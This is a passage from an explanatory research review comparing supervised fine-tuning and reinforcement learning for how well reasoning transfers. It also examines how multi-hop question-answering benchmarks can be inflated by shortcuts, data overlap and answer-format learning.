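Chu and colleagues also changed how the tasks looked while keeping the rules the same. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. RL raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because SFT also did poorly on the image version of the card game under the training rules, and ten more runs with different settings didn't fix that.

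When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no reward, and every RL run failed. RL also failed to rescue a checkpoint that had received too much SFT. Their experiment therefore compares SFT alone with a little SFT followed by RL.

### Why RL might disturb a model less

The usual explanation is that SFT trains a model on solutions that it might hardly ever have written, while RL trains it on its own. In the simplest version of each method, a training step on one question increases the following quantity:

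SFT: log P(supplied solution)

RL: the average, over the model's own sampled solutions, of reward × log P(solution)

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong solutions drop out of the second line, leaving SFT on the model's own correct solutions, which it generates anew as training goes on. (GRPO also makes the wrong solutions less probable.) RL therefore mostly makes the model do more reliably what it could already do sometimes, which should leave its other abilities, such as following instructions, largely intact. But RL can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces, which is why it failed on Llama without SFT.

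RL also filters its training questions to some extent. GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it earns the same reward, which tends to happen with very easy and very hard questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes RL's advantage in models that read images to this kind of implicit filtering, which favours medium-difficulty questions.

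Both explanations concern the training data. If they are right, SFT on solutions similar to the model's own, for questions of suitable difficulty, should transfer about as well as RL.

### Arithmetic training and HotpotQA

Kabra and colleagues made the most direct comparison on a multi-hop dataset. They trained two of their models on the 10,000 GSM-Infinite problems with SFT as well as RL. The table shows the scores on HotpotQA and on new arithmetic problems.

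| Model | Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-Infinite (accuracy) | 0.024 | 0.774 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-Infinite (accuracy) | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA (F1) | 0.594 | 0.576 | 0.666 |

The smaller model learned the arithmetic better with SFT than with RL, but its HotpotQA score rose by 4 points with SFT and 12 with RL. The larger model's score fell by 2 points with SFT and rose by 7 with RL. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT brought no improvement on HotpotQA. That is slightly too strong for the smaller model, although with 500 questions both SFT changes could be due to chance.

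The result fits the claim that RL generalises better, but it comes from one source dataset, one target dataset and two small models. The SFT data were also unusual because the program that generates the problems also generates their solutions, in a terse algebraic style: "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2." Qwen3 models normally write much longer chains of thought. SFT may have replaced these with a style that suits arithmetic templates but helps little with reasoning over ten paragraphs about a band or a film. RL did not have this effect because the models wrote their own solutions.

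### Models that ignored the new instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the test prompts renamed these commands as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. After SFT on answers alone, both models scored zero with the new names.

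To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the test in which the prompt required answers in numbers, but the scoring program still accepted only the old words. A model that followed the prompt would have scored zero. Qwen scored 93%, close to its 98% on the original puzzle. It could still solve the puzzles, but it now ignored the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

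To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied that part. For each training example, they replaced the four commands with random words and defined them in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the jack, queen and king. They also tried adding chains of thought. To get these, they trained a Qwen3-8B model on each task by RL, sampled 16 solutions per question from it and kept the correct ones. The table shows the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

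| Training | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, commands renamed as letters | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, original rule | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Cards, five instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, chains of thought | 100% | 73% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 97% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
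| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed commands, but they hardly helped with the rule Chu and colleagues used in their test, where the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Success rose only from 6% to 7%, compared with a rise from about 24% to 70% when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. This is probably because the model had never seen a number above 10 in training, so it had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the rule. Chains of thought enabled it to do both. Fixed prompts therefore explain the failure on Sokoban well, but only part of the failure on the original card game.

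SFT with both changes beat RL in every column of the table. With Llama, it also did better on every test except the five-card game, where RL solved 37% and SFT 23%. The comparison isn't quite fair to RL, because the main results include no RL run with varied prompts. Llama's RL run on Sokoban also reached only 43% on the original puzzle, so it had not learned the task properly. SFT with chains of thought but without varied prompts is a fairer comparison. It did better than RL on the card game and the harder puzzles, about as well on commands renamed as letters, and much worse on arbitrary symbols (22% against 55%).

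### Longer training and better solutions

Long chains of thought take a while to learn. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, using solutions from Qwen3-32B that all had correct final answers. One pass through the data lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.2% to 54.3%. Eight passes raised it to 68.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 44.6% after one pass and 63.3% after eight. A researcher who stopped after one pass could have concluded that SFT on mathematics doesn't transfer, and Ren and colleagues think that stopping too early explains some earlier reports of failure.

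The model's answers became much longer early in training, when scores were low, and then shorter as scores recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first copies the wordiness of the solutions and only later learns to use the steps.

Repeating the same problems helped. In two runs with the same number of training steps and examples per step, eight passes over 2,500 problems led to 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 problems led to 46.8%. However, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that OOD scores peak early in SFT and then decline, so the choice of checkpoint can decide the result.

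The quality of the solutions also mattered. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on short human-written solutions to the same mathematics problems, some with missing steps, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning on the long solutions raised it from 37.5% to 55.1%.

Another of their datasets, Countdown, bears directly on the original claim because it closely resembles GeneralPoints. It is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on long solutions to Countdown raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 53.0% and its score on LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 43.8%. The solutions contain almost no knowledge of science or programming, but they show the solver trying something, checking it and going back, and the model seems to have learned to do this on other problems. However,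 its IFEval score fell by three points.

Smaller models gained less from the same data. Ren and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the long mathematics solutions, and the smallest gained little or got worse on every test. Its answers also stayed long, which suggests that it learned only to copy the solutions' style.

Ren and colleagues also trained the largest model by GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, two in mathematics and three in other subjects. The SFT model had the advantage of learning from a larger model's solutions, whereas the GRPO model had to find its own. The runs also used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general.

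### Giving both methods the same number of solutions

RL usually trains on many more solutions than SFT, because the model attempts each question several times. In the ICML workshop paper *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science questions, planning and Chinese exams. RL with eight attempts per problem raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then built SFT datasets that matched the RL data in different ways.

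| What SFT and RL have in common | Solutions in the SFT data | SFT's average on the twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The problems | about 15,000, one per problem | below RL |
| The problems that RL solved at least once | about 10,000, one per problem | still below RL, but better than with all problems |
| The number of correct solutions | about 39,000 | slightly below RL |
| The total number of solutions | about 138,000, most of them wrong | about the same as RL |

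Removing the problems that RL never solved improved the average even though it made the dataset smaller. This fits the idea that RL benefits from ignoring questions that are too hard. The last row is more surprising because adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions often contain correct steps. If so, making wrong solutions less probable is unlikely to be the main reason RL transfers well.

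With one solution per problem, SFT also transferred better when the solutions came from the RL-trained copy of the model than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. This fits the idea that solutions close to the model's own do less damage. A mixture of 70% from the RL-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best. For the largest dataset, the best mixture was 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and it gave a higher average than RL.

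With a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, RL and the best SFT mixture effectively tied, averaging 42.5 and 42.6. SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone averaged 39.7. The 42.6 is the best of five SFT runs with different data, so the 0.1 difference is not evidence that SFT is better.

More solutions per problem may help because they include more examples of rare methods. Hou and colleagues had another model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets contained more examples of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often on other tasks. Hou and colleagues also analysed a highly simplified setting in which each question has K correct methods and one of them dominates the SFT data. In this setting, RL teaches the model all K methods about equally well. After SFT, the model can apply a method to new questions if that method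 makes up at least 1/log K of the training solutions, but if its share is 1/K or less, the model correctly answers at most half of the questions that need it. The analysis assumes that the model already knows the methods and only needs to learn which clues to attend to, so it illustrates the explanation more than it proves it.

The twelve-task averages don't measure reasoning alone. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, guessing should score at least 10%. The starting model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem only 1.1%. Poor reasoning is unlikely to produce a score that low, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of that model's outputs. This task alone adds 3.7 points to RL's lead over that SFT model in the average.

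### What is left of the claim

With varied prompts, good chains of thought and enough training, SFT transferred to new rules, harder puzzles and other subjects, and it roughly matched RL when the amount of data was the same, so the claim that SFT only memorises is wrong. But if the prompt never changes and the supplied solutions are short or very unlike the model's own, SFT can easily damage abilities the model already had. RL is less likely to do this under the same conditions because the model generates the solutions itself.

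Lin and colleagues took their chains of thought from a model trained by RL, and Hou and colleagues took most of their best data from one. Their results are good evidence that the data matter more than the training objective, but RL still has a practical advantage because someone had to run it to get those data. Ren and colleagues avoided running RL by using solutions from a larger model, which works only if a suitable larger model exists.

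None of these three replies tested a model on HotpotQA, 2Wiki or MuSiQue, so the main evidence for multi-hop questions is still the comparison by Kabra and colleagues. It gave both methods the same problems but met few of the other conditions. Both methods were trained with a fixed prompt containing the same three worked examples, which Lin and colleagues' results suggest harms SFT more. SFT used one short, templated solution per problem, while RL produced 16 attempts per problem, about 160,000 in total. Kabra and colleagues also left most SFT settings at the software's defaults and report no test of longer training.

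A fairer comparison would fine-tune the same models on correct solutions in their own style, using as many solutions as RL reinforced. Qwen3-0.6B solved only 2.4% of the arithmetic problems before training, so most of its solutions would have to come from its RL-trained copy, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment. With this comparison, the 8- and 9-point gaps on HotpotQA would probably shrink.

RL's advantage may be real for small models, even if good SFT data can remove it for larger ones. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from SFT with eight passes over long, correct solutions, while Kabra and colleagues found that RL improved models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HotpotQA. This is only a hint, because the training data differed.

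## What can a score on a second dataset show about reasoning?

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on HotpotQA and its score on 2Wiki rises by ten points. The model may have become better at combining facts, but other changes could also explain the gain. It may have become better at finding information in long passages or, if it has a search tool, at writing queries. It may have learned the expected answer format or a shortcut that works on both datasets. Both datasets draw on Wikipedia, so the fine-tuning text may have contained some of the facts in the test. The model's original training (pretraining) may also have included the test questions, and fine-tuning may have made the model better at recalling the answers.

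A score that stays the same is just as ambiguous. The model may have learned nothing useful, or it may have learned to combine facts but still not know the ones that the new questions need. It may give correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. Its score may also have been close to the highest achievable before fine-tuning.

A second dataset can't separate these explanations by itself, so several research groups have designed tests that rule out some of them.

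### Two-hop questions that take only one hop

To answer one HotpotQA question, a reader must give the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. One of the ten supplied paragraphs links the reserve to the bonobo, and another gives the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But the paragraph with the former name is the only one of the ten that describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without knowing anything about the reserve.

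Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine information from two paragraphs. It reads each paragraph separately, proposes an answer from each, and keeps the one from the paragraph that seems most likely to contain an answer. It reached an F1 of 67.1 on HotpotQA, when the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.8. When they cut each question to about five words, starting from the question word, the F1 was still 52.1.

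People can do this too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 without one of the two that the question was supposed to require. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example. In 26, part of the question was redundant, such as a long description of a company's founder when the company had only one. Eight more didn't combine facts at all, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Comparison questions were a better test. On those that clearly needed two facts, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

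Stronger distractors had less effect once the model was retrained on similar ones. When Min and colleagues chose new distractors that fooled their model, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining raised it to 60.1. A model can therefore fail on a second dataset because its old shortcut no longer works, and recover by learning a new one.

These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but not how much an ordinary model relies on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) developed a way to estimate this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* Their example is a question about a country that became independent in the year the Cold War began. A careful reader finds the year, 1947, and uses it to pick out India. A careless reader looks separately for any sentence about a country's independence and any sentence about the start of the Cold War, and still gets the right answer if the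 text has only one of each. Trivedi and colleagues call this careless method disconnected reasoning.

The probe runs the model twice on each question, removing a different one of the two supporting facts each time, and keeps the more confident answer. If that answer is right, the model could answer by disconnected reasoning, meaning without seeing the two facts together. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points could not be earned by disconnected reasoning. A much simpler and older type of model had roughly the same number of such points, so XLNet's higher score came mostly from questions that didn't require it to connect the two facts.

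The probe measures what a model could answer without connecting the two facts. When XLNet had both, it may well have connected them on some of those questions. Researchers could still use the probe to divide up a transfer gain by running it before and after fine-tuning. If the whole gain were in the part of the score that disconnected reasoning can achieve, it would be poor evidence of better reasoning. Models have improved a lot since 2020, but HotpotQA's questions haven't changed, so newer models can still use the same shortcuts.

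### How MuSiQue makes shortcuts harder

In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues explain the problem with a calculation. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a question with k hops right with probability p^k. A model that ignores all but the last hop succeeds with some probability r that doesn't depend on k. If p is 0.9, a model that works through every hop gets about 66% of four-hop questions right, so skipping to the last hop scores higher whenever r is above 0.66. A good dataset therefore keeps r well below p^k.

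One way they lowered r was to remove the linking name and drop questions that a model could still answer. They also dropped opening questions that a model could answer without any text. They used paragraphs that supported other single-hop questions as distractors, so that the relevant paragraphs wouldn't stand out. To measure the effect, they trained deliberately handicapped models on about 20,000 questions from each dataset. The table shows the F1 of the models' answers.

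| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| The supporting facts, but never all together | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

In the second row, a model got half the available F1 on 2Wiki without reading the question. So when the paragraphs are supplied, a gain on 2Wiki is weaker evidence of reasoning than the same gain on MuSiQue. The model with the 20-point lead on 2Wiki after training on MuSiQue was tested with a search tool, so it couldn't use this shortcut in the same form.

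MuSiQue still allows some shortcuts. Its one-paragraph score is 32.0, compared with 49.8 for the best full model in the paper. When Trivedi and colleagues applied their filter again to the finished validation set, 21% of the later-hop questions failed because they could still be answered without the linking name.

Comparing scores by number of hops is an easy extra check on whether a model works through each hop. A system that explicitly answered one hop at a time scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. These scores are close to the 58, 44 and 33 expected if each hop independently had about a 76% chance of being answered correctly. A model that produced the answer in one go scored about 42 whatever the number of hops. The lack of decline suggests that the model was often skipping hops, although longer questions may also differ in other ways.

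### Shared text and remembered answers

Overlap between the training and test questions can raise scores even more than shortcuts do. When Trivedi and colleagues split MuSiQue's questions at random, without keeping parts of the training questions out of the test set, the F1 of an ordinary model rose from 42.3 to 87.3. The one-paragraph model reached 85.1, and the model that never saw the question reached 69.5. Although the full test questions were new, many of their parts had appeared in training, and remembering those parts was almost enough to answer them.

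Researchers who train on one Wikipedia dataset and test on another need the same check for overlap between the two, and the result depends on how they define overlap. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the titles of the supporting Wikipedia articles in MuSiQue's training and validation sets. They found that only 1,424 of the 2,417 validation questions (59%) shared no supporting article with the training set. The overlap probably remains because Trivedi and colleagues kept the sets from sharing paragraphs, but different paragraphs from one article can still appear in both. Shared articles are a much smaller problem than shared answers, but they mean that the model has already been trained on text about some of the people and places in the test.

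Text from pretraining has a less direct effect on a transfer gain, because the starting model was trained on it too. If the model gives a memorized answer both before and after fine-tuning, that answer raises both scores equally and doesn't change the gain. Knowledge from pretraining inflates the gain only if fine-tuning makes the model better at recalling it. This is quite possible, since some researchers suspect that RL mainly brings out knowledge from pretraining, and Goel and colleagues found that training made their model consistently give answers it had previously given only occasionally.

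A closed-book test of both models would help separate better recall from better reasoning. If fine-tuning raises the score by eight points with documents and by six without them, better recall could explain most of the gain. Han and colleagues used such a test to remove the 3.5% of their MuSiQue test questions that their main model, Qwen3.8-27B, could answer without any documents. This reduces the influence of memory but doesn't eliminate it, because a model may still remember one of the two facts.

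### A trace of editing that transfers between datasets

*ChainCheck* is mainly about a different problem, which is that the way researchers build a test can give away the answer. Han and colleagues studied systems that judge whether a set of passages contains all the evidence needed to answer a question. Training and testing these systems requires incomplete sets, which researchers often make by editing complete ones. For example, one passage may name a film's director and another may give the director's birthplace. Replacing the director's name in the second passage breaks the chain, but it also puts a name where it doesn't belong, which a language model can often detect.

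Seven systems trained on edited passages from MuSiQue were tested on 2,276 pairs from HotpotQA, each made up of a complete and a broken set of passages. They scored the complete set higher in 97.5% to 99.8% of pairs (counting ties as half). A score this high on a second dataset doesn't require following a chain of reasoning, since a much cruder scorer reached 99.7% on 2,214 of the same pairs. That scorer used only the probability a language model assigned to the wording of each passage on its own, so it never compared the passages and couldn't have followed a chain.

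To separate the two abilities, Han and colleagues also replaced the name in both passages, which edits the text but keeps the chain intact. The trained systems still preferred the original to this version in 82% to 97% of pairs, so the editing affected their choices. They also preferred this version to the broken one in 69% to 96% of pairs, so the chain affected their choices too. In a further test designed to cancel out anything a system could learn from single passages, all 11 systems responded to whether the two passages contained the same name. However, even a good result on this test doesn't show multi-hop reasoning, because a program that only compared two strings got the maximum score.

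These systems judge evidence rather than answer questions, so the 99.7% is weak evidence of how high a question-answering score could be without reasoning. But Han and colleagues made the same kind of edit to both datasets, and their experiment shows that testing on a second dataset can't expose a flaw it shares with the first. 2Wiki's comparison questions, which follow patterns from HotpotQA, could cause a milder version of this problem. A target dataset that other people built by another method provides a stronger test.

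### Questions about invented facts

The most direct way to rule out remembered answers is to test models on made-up facts, as CofCA does with its rewritten questions. When Kabra and colleagues trained models on fictional worlds, scores rose on CofCA as well as on the original datasets, so memory can't account for the whole improvement.

However, the shortcuts may still work after the rewriting. If only one passage is about an animal, a model can find it without using the first fact, even if the animal is invented. The wording may also stay familiar. *Cofca* (2024) includes a prompt that tells a language model to write a new question from a passage while keeping an example's sentence structure. Gains on such questions are therefore good evidence that the model uses the supplied text, but weaker evidence that it combines facts from it.

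A low score on altered facts can also be misleading, because a model may reason correctly but rely on its memory instead of the passage. Han and colleagues found some evidence of this conflict. One untrained model scored passages lower when a name was consistently replaced with that of a real person or place, but on their MuSiQue test it did not do so when the new name was invented. Invented people are probably a better choice for such tests than false claims about real people.

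Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, went further and taught models the invented facts through fine-tuning. They made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, it included only the two facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With 30 phrasings of each question, there were 68,580 training examples.

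They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts. These facts were new, and the models had learned the two halves of each chain from separate examples, so they could succeed on the new two-hop questions only by combining the facts. They answered most of these questions correctly when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

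Another experiment by Balesni and colleagues shows that Llama 3 8B can combine facts without writing them down. They taught the model only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and relied on its existing knowledge for the second, such as who created that language. It then answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, well above chance, so the failure with fully invented chains came partly from the artificial setup. The model knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so it still failed on many questions for which it probably knew both facts. The researchers don't know why one familiar fact makes such a difference.

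The models also had some success without written reasoning when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is less convincing evidence of reasoning, because the names of the person and the city appear close together and a model can learn to associate them directly. Ordinary Wikipedia questions have the same weakness, since a page about a film may mention both its director and the director's home town.

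These experiments show that a model's score can rise from chance to high accuracy when the only change is that the model is allowed to write out the steps. A transfer test that requires an immediate answer could therefore miss a skill the model has. The experiments don't show whether fine-tuning on one dataset helps with another. They also tested recall and composition together, while most transfer tests on HotpotQA and MuSiQue supply the text or a search tool.

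### Checking the steps as well as the answer

If a model combines facts, the intermediate answers should often appear in its written reasoning. MuSiQue and CofCA supply these answers, so Kabra and colleagues counted how many of Qwen3-0.6B's responses contained the correct one for each hop, at several checkpoints during training. The share rose whether the model was trained on PhantomWiki or on the arithmetic problems of GSM-Infinite, even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

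This makes it less likely that the model only learned to present its final answer better. It also makes it less likely that the model relies on the simplest shortcuts, such as going to the only paragraph about an animal without needing to work out which animal lives in the reserve.

But the check only tests whether the intermediate answer appears as a string in the response. That answer is usually in the supplied paragraphs, so a model that copies more names will mention the right one more often by accident. A useful control would count the names from distractor paragraphs in the same responses. If those increased by the same proportion, the increase in intermediate answers would be little evidence of better reasoning. Even a correct chain doesn't prove that the model used it, since a model can write plausible steps and reach its answer another way.

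In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the steps separately. Each of their 967 questions has four hops, at least one involving arithmetic or counting, and comes with four single-hop questions. All the questions are multiple choice with four options. When models got all four single-hop questions right, they still answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought, so knowing the facts was not enough. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points, but it made practically no difference (−0.7 points) on questions where the models got three of the four single hops wrong.

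In the closed-book HotpotQA test, missing facts may therefore have hidden an improvement in the reasoning of the model trained on legal contracts. Gu and colleagues' method of asking the single-hop questions separately would help researchers check this, because they could then compare models on only the multi-hop questions for which both models know all the parts.

The score also depends on how the model has to answer. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 similar questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 25.7%, the level expected from guessing, to 53.6%. When the model had to write the answer itself, exact match rose only from 9.3% to 11.0%. They argue that the training taught the model to carry information from one hop to the next, but the small gain on written answers suggests that it also learned a lot about choosing between options.

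Finally, the highest achievable score may be well below 100. Trivedi and colleagues had people answer 125 questions from each dataset, and their F1 was 84.5 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2Wiki and 78.0 on MuSiQue. People lose points when they choose a slightly different phrase or when the reference answer is doubtful. A model can score higher than people by learning patterns specific to the dataset. One of Trivedi and colleagues' models reached 87.7 on 2Wiki after training on all of it, though it probably didn't reason better than the people did. A strong model that already scores near the maximum on the target dataset could learn a lot about reasoning and show almost no gain.

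### Is the gain larger than the source score predicts?

Models that do better on the dataset they were trained on usually do better on other datasets too. A new training method may therefore raise a model's score on a second dataset only because it produces a better model overall, without making the model's skills more general.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, studied this relation in more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They adapted most of the models to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, and tested them on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including HotpotQA. For each model, they plotted the SQuAD score (the in-distribution score) against the average score on the other datasets (the OOD score). They then fitted a line to the fully fine-tuned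 models and measured how far each model lay above or below it:

effective robustness = OOD score − OOD score that the line predicts from the in-distribution score

Suppose the line predicts 60 on the other datasets for a model that scores 80 on SQuAD. If the model scores 66 on them instead, its effective robustness is 6 points. A second model that scores 85 on SQuAD and 64 on the other datasets, as the line predicts, has an effective robustness of zero, even though it does better on both tests than a model with scores of 80 and 60. The line is straight only on a scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as one from 90% to 93%.

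Fully fine-tuned models stayed close to the line whatever their size or architecture, and two training methods designed to make models more robust didn't lift them above it. The models above the line had received little or no fine-tuning. They answered zero-shot, used examples in the prompt, or had been trained on a small number of examples. In this last group, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell as the number of training examples grew from 16 to 1,024. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best model with examples in the prompt by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets.

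In *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on multi-hop questions. They trained 72 models on SQuAD and ranked them by score on several datasets. The ranking on SQuAD was almost the same as the ranking on MuSiQue, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). For a version of HotpotQA with extra misleading paragraphs, the correlation with SQuAD was 0.89. SQuAD's questions don't require a model to combine paragraphs, so models that were better at basic reading comprehension also tended to do better on multi-hop questions. The MuSiQue result probably overstates this somewhat, because the study used only MuSiQue questions that were made from SQuAD questions.

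These results are from an earlier generation of models, most of which copied short answers out of a passage without writing any reasoning. The relation between SQuAD scores and scores on other datasets also varied. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, gains on SQuAD came with smaller improvements than usual, while on DROP, which requires some arithmetic, scores improved quickly once models passed an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues also used only SQuAD as the source dataset, so the relation might be quite different for models trained on MuSiQue or HotpotQA.

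Most multi-hop fine-tuning studies compare only two or three models, too few to fit a line that predicts scores on a second dataset from scores on the source dataset. Goel and colleagues' method, for example, had a larger lead over Search-R1 on HotpotQA and 2Wiki than on MuSiQue, the source dataset. MuSiQue is harder, so a small improvement there might well go with a larger one on easier questions, and the larger leads may not be more than the MuSiQue score would predict. Scores from a few dozen models trained on MuSiQue in different ways would show whether they are.

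Even a clear result above the line would not prove that a model had learned to combine facts. The zero-shot models in Awadalla and colleagues' study lay above it because they had not been trained on SQuAD and so had not specialised in it.

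## How much of the gain comes from learning the answer format?

Learning the answer format accounts for anywhere from almost none of the gain to nearly all of it, depending mostly on how often the starting model already gave answers in the form the scoring program expects. Suppose a model works out the correct answer to 50 of 100 questions, both before and after fine-tuning, and the program reads only the text between two answer tags. The model puts 20 of those correct answers between the tags before fine-tuning and 45 afterwards. Its score rises from 20% to 45%, a transfer gain of 25 points, although it solves no more questions.

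Learning one dataset's answer format can also lower the score on another. After fine-tuning on StrategyQA, a model may answer "yes" when a HotpotQA question asks who directed a film, which scores zero on both exact match and F1. A better scoring program could find a correct name that lacks tags, but it couldn't correct this error because the model never gave a name.

### A model that answered trivia questions with "True"

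Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, showed how quickly a model can start using the answer format from its training data on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another and whose answers are always "True" or "False". During training, they also tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with one exemplar in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". On English-German translation, the figure was over 99% after 500 steps.

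They call this format specialisation, meaning that the model keeps producing the format of its training data even when the prompt asks for another. They use "format" to mean whatever the training examples have in common, including language, length, punctuation and capitalisation.

To find out when the model learns the format, they compared the RTE data with a copy in which they had randomly shuffled the labels. A model trained on the shuffled copy can still learn to answer "True" or "False", but not when to give which answer. For each version, they computed the gradient (the direction in which a training step would change the model's parameters) from the same input sentences. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the start of training, the similarity was close to 1. The correct labels were changing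 the model in almost the same way as random ones, so it was learning little except the format. After 400 steps, when nearly all the trivia answers were "True" or "False", the similarity was only about 0.2. A short fine-tuning run can therefore change a target score a lot before the model has learned much about the task itself.

Their remedy, ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning), has two stages. The first trains only a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable vectors in front of the input, which should learn the format. The second freezes the soft prompt and fine-tunes the model with the prompt attached, so that the model itself learns less of the format. Wang and colleagues remove the soft prompt for tests in a different format. The table shows scores with one exemplar, before and after fine-tuning on RTE.

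| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
| WebQuestions, also general knowledge (exact match) | 9.7 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| XSum, news summaries (word overlap) | 6.4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| CB, another entailment dataset (accuracy) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and ProMoT both reached about 92% or 93% on RTE, so a model can learn that task without losing its ability to answer trivia questions. In one example, the models were given a news report on a motor race to summarize. The original model named the wrong Grand Prix, the model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote "True", and the ProMoT model named the right Grand Prix.

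Format specialisation can even hide a large gain. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 on English-French translation and tested it on English-German with four exemplars. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 8.8 to 0.2, while ProMoT raised it to 15.6. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model probably kept writing French, so its low score doesn't show that training on French made it worse at German.

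The soft prompt may hold more than the format. On RTE, training a soft prompt without changing the model raised accuracy from 47.7% to 91.3%. Either the model could already judge whether one sentence followed from another, or the soft prompt also learned much of the task. Training the soft prompt and the model in separate stages still matters, because when Wang and colleagues trained them together, the TriviaQA score was 0.75%.

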